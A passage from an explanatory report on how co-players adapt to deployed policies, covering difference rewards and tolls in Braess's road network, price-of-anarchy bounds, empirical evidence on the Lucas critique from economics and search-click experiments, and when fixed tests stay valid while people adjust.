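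Her own journey always gets shorter, but her score rises only while fewer than about 500 drivers use the shortcut.

*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* points out that any score of this form is aligned, whatever fixed action stands in for the agent's absence. Giving every agent the total welfare as its score, with nothing subtracted, is also aligned, but in a large system an agent would then struggle to tell its own effect from everyone else's. Subtracting the others' part removes much of this noise, so agents learn more easily. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer found in experiments that scores of this kind did better than a shared one.

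When co-players adapt, a router's choice today can change what other routers do tomorrow, and removing that router alone then leaves a term that no longer cancels. For exact alignment, Wolpert and Tumer remove everything the choice influences. If it influences every router, the subtracted term is a constant, and the router again learns from total welfare with all its noise. Their simulations used a rough approximation that ignored any influence passing through the other routers' learning, which is one of the ways co-players respond.

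The approximation still worked fairly well. Wolpert and Tumer simulated networks of 5 to 18 routers and compared difference rewards with the common rule of sending each packet along its lowest-cost route. In one network, adding a link raised the average cost per packet from 8.07 to 10.40 under the common rule but lowered it to 7.88 with difference rewards. In a few cases, adding a link raised the cost under both methods, but by less with difference rewards.

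However, an aligned reward is of little use to an agent that cannot work out how to increase it. The routers' learning method was crude, so for some decisions the researchers replaced it with a calculation that used full knowledge of the traffic. Without that calculation, routers with difference rewards did worse than routers using the common rule in a larger network with many routing choices.

### Potential games

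A potential game has a single function, called the potential, that changes by the same amount as any agent's payoff when that agent alone changes its policy. Difference rewards create a potential game in which the potential is total welfare.

If the agents have finitely many policies and improve their difference rewards one at a time, total welfare rises at every step. They can never return to an earlier combination of policies, so they must eventually reach an equilibrium. The best possible combination is also an equilibrium, since no agent could increase total welfare by changing its policy alone. A co-player's response does no harm in this setting, because raising its own difference reward raises total welfare again.

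Braess's network is a potential game even without any change to the drivers' incentives, but its potential differs from total travel time. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007) considers roads on which T cars each take aT + b minutes. The total travel time on such a road is aT² + bT, but selfish drivers collectively minimise the sum of ½aT² + bT over all roads, which counts only half of the congestion term. As the 4,000 drivers move to the shortcut, this sum falls from 220,000 to 160,000, while total travel time rises from 260,000 minutes to 320,000.

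### A toll on the congested roads

A city can supply the missing half with a toll. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) traces the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed in 1920 that each road user should pay for the costs they impose on others. A driver on a narrow road with T cars delays each of the others by a hundredth of a minute, so her toll is worth (T − 1)/100 minutes, or about T/100. Her journey time plus her tolls then equals the negative of her difference reward.

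With the toll, using a narrow road costs T/100 + T/100 = T/50. When both narrow roads carry T cars, the shortcut costs 2T/50 and an old route costs T/50 + 45. Drivers stop switching when the two are equal:

$$\frac{2T}{50} = \frac{T}{50} + 45 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 2{,}250$$

Every driver uses one narrow road, and those on the shortcut use two. If x drivers take the shortcut, then 2T = 4,000 + x, so x = 500. They need 22.5 + 22.5 = 45 minutes, and the other 3,500 need 22.5 + 45 = 67.5. The average is

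$$\frac{500 \times 45 + 3{,}500 \times 67.5}{4{,}000} \approx 64.7$$

Without tolls it was 80. No other division of the traffic does better than the one with tolls, because total travel time is T²/50 + 45(8,000 − 2T), which is lowest at T = 2,250.

Including tolls, every journey now costs the equivalent of 90 minutes, compared with 80 without tolls, so drivers are worse off if the city keeps the revenue. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* makes the same point about taxes that the authorities keep. If the city shares the revenue equally, each driver gets back about 25.3 minutes' worth, and the average cost falls to 64.7. The refund barely affects anyone's choice of route, because a driver recovers only one 4,000th of her own toll.

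Changing the objective does not make the fixed test better at predicting what happens under general adoption. The first driver to try the shortcut would still cut her total cost, tolls included, from 85 to 80. But the advantage now disappears once 500 drivers have followed her, the point at which further use would start to harm the group as a whole.

### Smoothness bounds

The drivers may still reach a poor equilibrium, or none at all. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) shows how to bound the damage without predicting where they end up.

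Let C<sub>i</sub>(s) be agent i's cost in outcome s and C(s) the sum over all agents. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two outcomes s and s*,

$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s)$$

To get the left side, take each agent in turn, switch it alone from s to its part in s*, record its cost, and add up the results. Now let s be an equilibrium and s* the best outcome. No agent gains by switching alone, so C(s) is at most the left side. Rearranging gives

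$$C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*)$$

provided that μ is below 1. For any road network where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 satisfy the condition. The total time in the worst equilibrium is therefore at most 2.5 times the lowest possible. The bound of 2 for shared hiring algorithms rests on a similar comparison.

The proof uses only one property of equilibrium, that no agent would have done better by switching to one fixed alternative. Roughgarden therefore extends the bound to learners with no external regret. Their average total cost over time is eventually at most 2.5 times the lowest possible, even if the drivers never stop changing routes. A similar bound holds when drivers make small mistakes. If no driver could cut her cost by more than about 9% by switching, the factor rises from 2.5 to about 2.9.

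This result is strong on behaviour, but its bound on outcomes is sometimes loose. In Braess's network, the bound of 2.5 times the best average is about 162 minutes, yet no choice of routes can push the average above 85. The bound also permits the rise from 65 minutes to 80 that the shortcut causes, so a designer cannot use it to decide whether to open a road.

Smoothness arguments give no useful bound for some games. Learners with no external regret can end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so no smoothness argument can guarantee them more than a third of the payoff from cooperation. Roughgarden also describes models of network formation in which agents choose their links and a disconnected network has infinite cost. Switching one agent's links at a time can disconnect the network, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019)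 adds that the method gives only an upper limit, and the true worst case may be better.

### Simultaneous moves and poor equilibria

Under difference rewards, a change that raises one agent's score is guaranteed to be beneficial if the others stay put, but not if several agents move at once. Suppose the city sets each day's toll from the previous day's traffic, and drivers expect the previous day's travel times. After a day on the old routes, expected travel time plus toll is 80 for the shortcut and 85 for an old route, so all 4,000 drivers take the shortcut and need 80 minutes. The next day the totals are 160 for the shortcut and 125 for an old route, so they all go back. The average journey alternates between 65 and 80 minutes and never reaches the optimum of 64.7.

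Supporters reply that real drivers do not all switch overnight. Sandholm's *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* proposes road prices under which drivers who adjust by any reasonable short-sighted process eventually learn to behave efficiently. His *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (2004) proves a similar result for other activities that harm third parties, if total payoffs are concave. Roughly, this means that total welfare has a single peak, as it does in Braess's network, so gradual adjustment leads to the best outcome from any starting point. These results do not cover the daily swings described above, because there everyone reacts at once.

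When welfare has several local maxima, agents who change one at a time, each only when the change raises welfare, may get stuck at a poor one. Suppose Ann can take road P, or road Q followed by a lane. Ben can take road Q, or road P followed by a different lane. P and Q each take 10 minutes with one car and 20 with two, and each lane takes 19 minutes. The best arrangement has Ann on P and Ben on Q, for a total of 20 minutes. If they start with Ann on Q and Ben on P, each also has to take a lane, and their total is 58 minutes. If either one then switches alone, the total rises to 59, so neither switches.

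Without tolls, Ann would switch to P and save 9 minutes, and Ben would then move to Q, which brings them to the best arrangement. With a toll equal to the delay caused to others, she would pay 10 on P, so she stays where she is. Ben stays for the same reason. The toll makes Ann count the harm to Ben correctly, since her switch alone would raise the total from 58 minutes to 59. But it also prevents the selfish switch that would have led them both to a much better arrangement.

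In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) calculated the highest possible price of anarchy, measured in total travel time, across all networks with a finite number of drivers. In the table of their results, "local" means that the toll on a road depends only on that road's traffic and travel times.

| How travel time can rise with traffic | No toll | Toll equal to the delay caused | Best local toll |
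|---|---|---|---|
| In a straight line | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.01 |
| Up to the square | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.10 |
| Up to the fourth power | 267.64 | 391.00 | 55.45 |

The toll that perfectly aligns individual moves has a worse guarantee than no toll. It makes the best arrangement an equilibrium, but drivers may not reach it. Paccagnan and colleagues note that this toll always produces the optimum in models that treat traffic as a continuous flow. It also approaches the optimum in any given network as the number of drivers grows. The bad cases therefore matter more for a few large agents, such as delivery fleets, than for thousands of commuters. For small groups, a designer can choose incentives based on their worst case instead of exact alignment. The guarantees for the best local tolls also hold for learners with no external regret.

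### What the designer has to know

A difference reward requires the designer to know total welfare both with and without the agent, but the proxy was often a substitute for total welfare in the first place. If the city's version of G includes travel time but not emissions or accidents, drivers' incentives will be fully aligned with G, but G will still be a proxy.

Supporters reply that the designer needs only the part of welfare that each agent affects. To set a toll, the city has to know how many cars are on a road, how much another car slows them, and, because drivers pay in money, what a minute is worth to them. It doesn't have to know where anyone is going.

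A toll that rises with traffic works better than one fixed in advance. Suppose drivers choose between a wide road that takes 40 minutes and a narrow one that takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on it. A city that expects 1,000 cars sets a fixed toll on the narrow road, which drivers value at 10 minutes of travel. If 4,000 cars turn up, 3,000 take the narrow road and the average journey is 32.5 minutes. A toll that rose with traffic would have split the cars equally between the roads and cut the average to 30 minutes. The fixed toll is still better than no toll, which gives an average of 40 minutes.

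Outside road traffic, it is often harder to work out what would have happened without an agent's action. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) computes this by replaying one step of a simulated fire without an agent's firefighting. The comparison is exact, but few real systems can be replayed. For teams of language models, which produce long texts, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses approximations on the grounds that direct estimation would take too much computation.

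Designers can also estimate G from data, but they may choose the wrong form for it. *COSAC* (2026) tested a game in which the reward depended on the combination of two agents' actions. A model that summed each agent's separate contribution explained only 18 per cent of the variation in reward on new data. Adding terms for pairs of actions raised this to 64 per cent, assigned credit to each agent more accurately and helped the agents learn. The algebra of difference rewards is exact for whatever G the designer uses, so errors in G pass directly into the incentives.

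### Agents outside the designer's control

Wolpert and Tumer could assign a score to every router, whereas a navigation company can change the advice it gives its own users but can't charge the users of other apps. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 drivers in Braess's network follow an app that minimises total travel time, and the rest minimise their own. The 3,000 selfish drivers all take the shortcut. The app sends its users along the old routes, 500 on each, so each narrow road carries 3,500 cars. The average journey falls from 80 minutes to 72.5, but the app's users take 80 minutes while everyone else takes 70. Any one of the app's users would save time by deleting it. The app would need 3,500 drivers to reach the lowest average journey time.

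A road authority avoids this problem by charging everybody, but it then has to decide what to do with the money. Marden and Wierman proved that no scheme can both make the agents' payoffs add up to total welfare (budget balance) and guarantee that the best outcome is an equilibrium. Refunding the tolls equally comes close to doing both with 4,000 drivers, but with two or three agents, each would recover much of its own toll. Marden and Wierman avoid this limit by letting payoffs depend on extra information about the state of the system, which again requires someone with the power to set everyone's payoffs.

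*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists changing membership and partly aligned agents among the open problems for teams of learning agents. Both problems arise as soon as other people can add their own agents to the system. A selfish newcomer's response to the existing agents can reduce total welfare even if every agent the designer controls has the right objective.

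## How large is the response? Evidence from economies and markets

Retraining and tolls both take resources, and neither is worth much if the other agents barely react. To measure how wrong a fixed-behaviour estimate is, researchers need to compare it with what happens after people react and rule out other causes of the difference, such as drift or an estimate that was poor from the start. The studies that come closest to doing this report very different results. In a French employment programme, other people's losses cancelled most of the apparent gain, while ordinary changes in American interest rates seem to have altered people's behaviour very little.

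### Modest changes in monetary policy

Lucas was concerned with changes in policy rules, but central banks mostly make small adjustments under existing rules. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, worked out when such adjustments leave people's behaviour much as it was. In their model, the central bank occasionally switches between regimes of slow and fast money growth. The public cannot see which regime is in force and infers it from recent money growth.

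The direct effect of an increase in money growth here is the effect it would have if people's beliefs about the regime stayed fixed, and the expectations-formation effect comes from changes in those beliefs.

The table shows the effects on output four years after several simulated increases, measured in standard deviations of the direct effect. When the regimes are far apart, money grows by an average of 3 per cent a year in the slow regime and 13 per cent in the fast one. In the close case, which is loosely based on American data, the rates are 6.4 and 9.4 per cent.

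| Increase in money growth | Regimes | Direct effect | Expectations-formation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, for 48 months | Far apart | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| Half as large, for 48 months | Far apart | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| Large, for 4 months | Far apart | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| Small, for 48 months | Far apart, but the fast one usually lasts only a year | 3.45 | −1.20 |
| Small, for 48 months | Close | 3.32 | −0.06 |

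In the first row, a forecaster who assumes fixed behaviour predicts a large rise in output, but output ends up almost where it would have been anyway, because people gradually become convinced that the fast regime has begun and their changed behaviour cancels the direct effect. The four-month burst adds up to the same total increase. It convinces people almost at once, but they change their minds when it stops, so after four years little remains of either the direct effect or the effect of their changed behaviour. The forecaster would still be badly wrong during the burst.

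For real policies, Leeper and Zha propose a "modesty statistic":

$$Z = \frac{\text{direct effect of the policy}}{\text{standard deviation of the direct effect}}$$

A policy is modest if the absolute value of Z is well below 2, because its effects then look normal for the current regime and give people no reason to think the regime has changed. An economist can calculate Z from the fixed-behaviour model alone.

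They applied it to a statistical model of the American economy, fitted to monthly data from 1959 to 1998. If the Federal Reserve had decided in September 1990 to hold its main interest rate at 8.2 per cent for four years, Z would have been −7.1 for output, so the model's forecast would have been unreliable. If it had instead raised the rate to 8.7 per cent in October and then to 8.95 per cent until January, Z would have been only −0.7 for output and −1.5 for prices.

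By the model's forecasts, even this smaller change would have raised the chance of a recession in 1991 from 27 per cent, under the interest rates the bank actually chose, to 53 per cent. It would also have raised the chance of inflation below 5.5 per cent in 1992 from 47 to 67 per cent. A policy can therefore have substantial effects without being unusual enough to change how people behave.

However, Z measures how unusual a policy is, not how people react to it. Leeper and Zha infer that behaviour would have stayed the same, but nobody observed the public under the alternative policy. As evidence, they note that the estimated effects of monetary policy were broadly similar in different periods. This could mean that people hardly respond to changes in policy, or that policy never changed enough to make them respond.

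Rudebusch (2005) examined these explanations in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*. American monetary policy appeared to have changed over the decades, yet statistical tests often found no break in the fitted relationships. He showed that this result is to be expected even if people look ahead as Lucas assumed. In plausible models of such behaviour, policy changes of the size seen in the past alter the fitted relationships, but too little for the tests to detect.

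Models designed to stay reliable when policy changes may not do better in practice. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003), in *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models*, found that some forward-looking models were less stable than backward-looking ones that fitted the data better. An economist who adopts a forward-looking model to avoid the Lucas critique may therefore end up with larger errors. The finding doesn't show that people ignore the future, because the forward-looking models may have described their expectations badly.

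### Estimating the response from past announcements

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, offer a way to account for people's reactions without fully modeling their preferences. They assume a central bank's rule affects people's behavior only through the interest rates they expect it to produce. An economist can then combine the measured effects of past policy surprises and announcements to match the interest rates people would expect under a new rule.

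Suppose an unexpected rise of one point in this year's rate lowers output by 0.4 per cent, and news of a one-point rise next year lowers this year's output by 0.3 per cent. A plan to raise the rate by one point this year and half a point next year should lower this year's output by 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 per cent. A forecaster who assumed that nobody expected next year's rise would predict only 0.4 per cent. The measured effect of the news includes people's reactions to it, so the economist does not have to predict them.

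The method requires a roughly linear economy and several distinct kinds of past surprise. It also leaves out some of the responses that concerned Lucas. In his model of the Phillips curve, erratic policy changed how sellers interpreted a given price rise, and combining past announcements would not reproduce that change.

Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, compare policies that work through announcements with policies that surprise the public in every period. They accept that the Lucas critique still applies to the second kind if the surprises are large or continue for long, since people would eventually notice the pattern and adjust. They consider the usual forecasts sensible for modest changes over short periods.

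Their example is a central banker in early 2006 who has to choose interest rates for the next eight quarters. Assuming that the public would be surprised every quarter, they calculated that the best policy was much tighter than the one the Federal Reserve followed. That policy would have required large surprises quarter after quarter, which makes the assumption hard to believe. An optimiser can therefore choose a policy for which its own forecasts are invalid, even if they are adequate for ordinary policies.

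Errors that have nothing to do with people changing their behaviour may be just as important. Kitagawa and Martinalli also compared a rule that treats the estimated effects of policy as exact with one that allows for uncertainty about them. In their simulations, the typical loss from not choosing the best path was almost eight times as large under the first rule when policy came as a surprise, and three times as large when it was announced.

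### Job placement in France

In 2007, the French government began an experiment in which private agencies helped young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. Each participant was supposed to meet a personal caseworker every week. A standard trial would offer the programme to some job seekers at random and compare them with the rest. Any jobs that participants took from the others would then count towards the programme's measured success.

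In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) avoided the problem by randomising twice. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers to receive an offer (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent). Then they chose the individuals at random within each area. The areas with no offers showed what happened without the programme.

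After eight months, job seekers who were offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same areas who were not. But those who were not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas where the programme did not operate. The programme therefore raised the chance of a stable job for those offered it by only about 0.4 points, about a sixth of the gain a standard trial would have reported.

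Researchers had previously compared areas with and without a programme and reached mixed conclusions. Such areas may differ in other ways, for example because governments start programmes where jobs are already scarce. Crépon and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the shares at random.

The estimate of displacement is imprecise. The loss of 2.1 points is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. For fixed-term contracts of more than six months, the loss was 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Displacement should worsen as more people in an area receive an offer, but the researchers could not detect this. They suggest that the experiment may have been too small to reveal it.

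Other patterns in the results are also evidence of displacement. The losses tended to be larger for graduates who competed mainly with other graduates. Those who competed with a wider group may have shared the losses with people outside the study, such as less educated workers. The losses were also largest in weak labour markets, especially when the recession arrived. This fits a model in which employers do not create enough new jobs to match job seekers' extra effort. In standard models where they do, one person's search does not reduce anyone else's chance of finding a job.

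Only 35 per cent of people offered the programme enrolled, according to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials of social programmes. Displacement also affected those who did not take up the offer, which offset some of the gain for those who enrolled. The gains did not last, and Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme created a negligible number of jobs for its cost.

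Displacement is the composition argument at work, with a limited number of vacancies in place of crowded roads.

### School attendance in Mexico

The Mexican anti-poverty programme Progresa ran a large randomised trial of cash payments in rural communities from 1997 to 1999. Families received the money only if they met conditions such as sending their children to school. The economists Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin had used the trial to test a structural model, which predicts school attendance from an account of how families make decisions. *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (Chen, 2018) compared the model's predictions with those of five machine-learning methods, which use patterns in the data without an account of how families decide.

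The machine-learning methods did slightly better than the structural model, though they should have done much worse if payments changed families' decision rules as Lucas's argument suggests. Across eight groups of children, the largest error in predicted attendance by any machine-learning method was 6.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the structural model. Chen concluded that the policy did very little to undermine the predictions.

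Part of this success came from easy cases, because almost all children between 6 and 11 went to primary school anyway and there was little behaviour to change. Errors in the predictions for individual children can also cancel out in an average. Among children aged 13 and over who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, the most accurate method predicted about 80 per cent of individual decisions correctly.

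The structural model did better in simulations over many years. Its errors stayed within 10 percentage points, while some machine-learning methods were off by as much as 30. But Chen attributes the larger errors to poor predictions of family income and pregnancies, so those errors are not evidence of a response to the policy either.

The comparison is a real test of the Lucas critique if the methods had to predict the effect of a payment that no family in their data had received. It reveals less if the data already included families receiving the payments, because the predictions then rely only on the assumption that families will continue to behave the same way.

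### Stock-market strategies after publication

Financial economists have published many company characteristics that seem to predict share returns. An investor can try to profit by buying shares with high predicted returns and selling those with low ones. If such a strategy does worse than its historical record, researchers may have overfitted by finding a pattern that was partly luck, or traders may have read about the strategy and competed its profits away.

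McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separated these explanations by following 97 predictors through the period the original researchers studied, the period between the end of their data and publication, and the period after publication. Returns that were due to luck should disappear as soon as the original data end, but most traders could learn about a strategy only once it was published.

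Average returns were 26 per cent lower between the end of the original data and publication than in the original data, and 58 per cent lower after publication. A strategy that had earned 1 per cent a month would earn 0.74 per cent before publication and 0.42 per cent after it. McLean and Pontiff treat the first fall as the most that overfitting could explain, because traders who learned of the research before publication may have caused part of it. They attribute the further fall, 32 per cent of the original return, to traders who acted on the publication.

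An investor who had tested a strategy on new data before publication would therefore have avoided the effects of overfitting but still expected too high a return. About 43 per cent of the return that remained in that test disappeared after publication.

Drift could explain some of the fall, since trading became cheaper over the same decades. But the predictors were published at different times, so a general trend alone would not produce a fall after each publication. Returns also remained higher for strategies that relied on shares that were risky or difficult to trade, where traders would find it hardest to compete the profits away. The fall was larger for predictors with higher original returns. Traders would find these predictors more attractive, but higher original returns are also more likely to be partly due to luck, so this finding is weaker evidence of adaptation.

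### Clicks on search results

People may click on the top search result because it is the best one or because it is at the top, and records of past clicks do not show which. This is a problem for a search engine that scores its results by clicks. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, separated the two reasons with a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. For each new search, the extension randomly either left the page alone or made a change, such as swapping the first two results. The 85 participants made about 57,000 clicks over five months, almost all of them on Google.

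Google's top result received 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place. When the extension moved it to second place, it received 24 per cent, or 44 per cent fewer clicks. Moving it to third place reduced its clicks by more than half. Since the result was the same and its position was randomised, its quality cannot explain the difference.

The effect was even greater when the page also contained adverts or a box of shopping offers. On searches that normally showed a shopping box, the top result lost 66 per cent of its clicks from the combined effect of a lower place and the adverts and box above it. These searches made up only 3.2 per cent of the total, but they matter because the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in this way.

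Position matters less in some settings. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search adverts, in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per appearance, an increase of about 21 per cent on the second slot's average of 0.023. An advert that dropped from first to second place therefore lost about 17 per cent of its clicks, well under half the proportional loss for Google's top result.

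In every arrangement that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried, the first result received the most clicks on average. A search engine that ranked results by their latest clicks would therefore tend to keep its starting order, even if a better one existed, which makes each of these rankings close to performatively stable. Clicks still carried some information about quality, since Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when they were placed first.

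This could happen even if users kept the same habits. A person who usually clicks near the top will choose a different page when the order changes, so a live trial would reveal the effect, but a test on old click records would not.

The experiment does not include slower reactions. Over a longer period, people might switch to another search engine, and website owners might redesign their pages to suit a new ranking. The researchers assumed that one rearranged page would not affect how people used later ones, and they kept the changes small for that reason. The European Commission had to stop a similar experiment on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

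### What makes a response large

These studies differ in many ways, so comparisons between them give only a rough idea of what matters. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable.

In Leeper and Zha's simulations, halving a sustained increase in money growth reduced the expectations-formation effect on output by more than four-fifths. People in the model largely ignored the smaller change because it still looked like normal policy. A developer who estimated the sensitivity ε defined by Perdomo and colleagues only from small changes could therefore miss the response to larger ones. How long a change lasts may matter as much as its size, although the evidence for this comes from an economic model rather than observed behaviour.

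Whether people know about a change matters most when they respond deliberately. Traders cannot copy a strategy they have never heard of, and profits from a strategy fell further once it was published. But people can respond to a change even if nobody tells them about it. In early tests of the browser extension, rearranging the results had a large effect on users' clicks, although the researchers found no sign that users noticed.

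High stakes give people more reason to adapt, if adapting is easy enough. The difficulty of adapting is probably why published strategies kept more of their profits in shares that were hard to trade. With search results, low stakes may discourage adapting, because few people will spend time comparing ten links when the first looks good enough. Position had a larger effect in searches that returned many results, where comparing them all would take the most work.

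Scarcity can make a fixed test badly wrong even when nobody notices the policy or changes their habits. A graduate who takes a vacancy leaves one fewer for the others, and in the French experiment this effect was largest where jobs were hardest to find. Traders likewise compete for a limited number of underpriced shares. A Mexican child who stays in school usually takes nothing from other children, so predictions based on individual families left out less.

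## How fast do others adapt? When a fixed test remains approximately valid

Other agents take time to adapt, even when they eventually change a lot. Traders have to read about a published strategy before they can copy it, and a city's drivers do not all discover a shortcut on the day it opens. Until they adapt, a test against their old behaviour is nearly accurate, so a developer who retests often enough may keep the error small.

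Timescale separation means that one party adapts so much faster than another that an analyst can treat the slow party as fixed and the fast one as fully adjusted. If co-players take years to change and the developer retests every month, each fixed test stays approximately valid until the next one.

If co-players adapt within hours, a test against their old behaviour is useless within a day. The developer should instead test the policy against the co-players' best responses to it, as a leader in a Stackelberg game would. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, discussed below, applies this standard to prediction models, judging a model by its loss on the data that would result if it stayed in use until people stopped adjusting. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls this loss the long-term performative risk.

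When agents adapt at similar speeds, neither holding the others fixed nor assuming their best response works. Suppose two shops both review their prices every month. A test that holds the rival's prices fixed is out of date by the next review. A test against the rival's best response assumes a price the rival may never reach, because the first shop will have changed its own prices again by then.

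### A validity window

Suppose a policy scores 80 points in a fixed test but will score 60 once everyone has adapted, so the final gap Δ is 20 points. Suppose also that co-players who have not yet adapted do so at a constant rate r. After t weeks, a share e<sup>−rt</sup> of them still behave as before. If each co-player who adapts adds equally to the gap, then

$$\text{gap}(t) = \Delta\,(1 - e^{-rt})$$

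Let δ be the largest error the developer will accept. Setting the gap equal to δ and solving for t gives the time at which the test expires:

$$t = -\frac{\ln(1 - \delta/\Delta)}{r}$$

With r = 0.1 a week and δ = 5 points, the window is about 2.9 weeks, by which time a quarter of the co-players have adapted. Doubling r would halve the window. If the final gap were 10 points instead of 20, the window would be 6.9 weeks, and if it were below 5 points, the test would remain approximately valid indefinitely. A quick approximation, δ/(rΔ), slightly underestimates the window, giving 2.5 weeks in the first case.

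*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) describes the same process in rounds. In one of its examples, each round replaces a fixed share of the old data with data that reflect the current model. Replacing 9.5 per cent a week corresponds to r = 0.1. A model's average loss on a mixture of old and new data is the average of its losses on each, weighted by their shares, so in this example the gap follows the curve exactly.

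After release, a developer can estimate r and Δ by measuring the gap twice, while keeping some regions on the old policy to account for drift. If the gap is G<sub>1</sub> after t weeks and G<sub>2</sub> after 2t weeks, the formula for the gap implies

$$e^{-rt} = \frac{G_2}{G_1} - 1, \qquad \Delta = \frac{G_1}{1 - e^{-rt}}$$

Gaps of 6.6 points after four weeks and 11 after eight give r ≈ 0.10 and Δ ≈ 20. If the second reading were 12 points, r would be 0.05 and Δ would be 36. But the window would only change from 2.9 to 3.0 weeks, because it depends mostly on how fast the gap grows at first. Early readings are therefore a better guide to when to retest than to how large the gap will eventually be.

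An online firm can isolate adaptation by showing the same page on the same day to two groups, one that has seen the new design for weeks and one that has never seen it. Any difference in behaviour comes from what the first group has learned. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, developed experiments at Google to measure this learning. They studied "ads blindness", in which people who have seen poor adverts become less likely to click on adverts in general. They also built a model that predicts the long-term effect of a change from measurements taken in a short test.

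Before release, a developer has no measurements for the new policy. They may be able to estimate r from earlier releases. If they know how sensitive people are, they can use the bound on the fixed test's error given by performative prediction to set an upper limit on Δ.

The formula fails if all co-players switch together. Suppose nobody reacts for ten weeks and then everybody does on the same day, perhaps because a newspaper has explained how to exploit the policy. The average delay is ten weeks, as it is when r = 0.1, but the gap stays at zero until that day and then jumps to 20 points. The readings at four and eight weeks would both be zero, so they couldn't be used to predict the jump.

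The gap also may not grow in proportion to the number of people who adapt. In Braess's network, the average journey gets slightly shorter as the first 500 drivers move to the shortcut, so early measurements would show an improvement even though journeys eventually get longer.

Trivedi and colleagues expect the problem to grow with capability. They also argue that reactions to more capable systems will involve sharper shifts, but give no measurements to support this. If they are right, early test results will be least useful for the most capable systems.

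### Retraining while people are still adjusting

*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) gives the example of loan applicants who open new credit lines to look more creditworthy, which takes time. A bank that retrains its model every month will fit each new version to people who are still adjusting to the previous one.

Brown and colleagues worked out when such retraining settles down. In their framework, the data in each round depend on the current model and on the data from the round before:

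$$d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\, \theta_t)$$

Here ε limits how far the data can move per unit change in either the model or the previous data. Retraining in every round converges if

$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1$$

where β and γ describe the shape of the loss, as before. This is stricter than the condition for people who react at once, which was εβ/γ < 1.

The reason is that people keep reacting after the first round. If the model's setting rises by 1 and stays there, the data move by up to ε in the first round, a further ε² in the second, ε³ in the third and so on. The total is at most ε/(1 − ε). Replacing ε with this total in the older condition gives the new one.

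A developer who measures the response too early may therefore expect retraining to converge when it does not. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the data are a single number, d, that becomes 1 + εd + εθ in the next round, and β equals γ, so the older limit is 1. If ε is 0.6, the response after one round is 0.6, which is below that limit. But the full response is 1.5, and each retraining step is 1.2 times as large as the last, so the model never settles.

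The developer could also wait for the data to settle before each retraining. Brown and colleagues compared this with retraining every round in a simulation of loan applicants. They used three copies of a dataset of 18,357 people as three groups. The first group reacted to the current model, the second to the previous one and the third to the one before that. Retraining every round took less time to settle. Waiting for all three groups to catch up needed fewer retrainings when the applicants' response was weak or moderate, which matters if retraining is expensive.

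In one set of simulations, the group that reacted fastest received 2.4 per cent more favourable predictions than the slowest group over the first ten rounds when the bank retrained constantly, and 2.1 per cent more when it waited. So even a temporary gap between test and deployment can affect some people more than others.

Both the validity window and the convergence condition assume that old models gradually lose their influence. Farina and Perdomo dropped this assumption and let the data depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. They showed that a no-regret algorithm still produces a stable sequence of models, although stability again does not account for how people would have reacted to other models.

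### When slow co-players anticipate a fast one

A developer who retrains a model every hour can be wrong to treat people who change their habits once a month as fixed. As *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) explains, these slow co-players may learn how the fast algorithm reacts and choose their behaviour with that reaction in mind.

Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every few hours, while spammers rewrite their messages once a week. The clicks a spammer gets over the week then depend mostly on filters that have already been retrained on the new messages. A sensible spammer therefore writes the message that will still get through after this retraining, rather than the one that best evades today's filter.

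Zrnic and colleagues also cite Möhlmann and Zalmanson's study of ride-hailing drivers. Drivers sometimes logged off together, which made the pricing algorithm raise fares, and then logged back on to collect them.

A fixed test would reveal no fault in either algorithm, since each may be performing as well as possible given the current messages or the current number of drivers. But the drivers' behaviour depends on the algorithm's rule for updating prices, so the company needs to test that rule.

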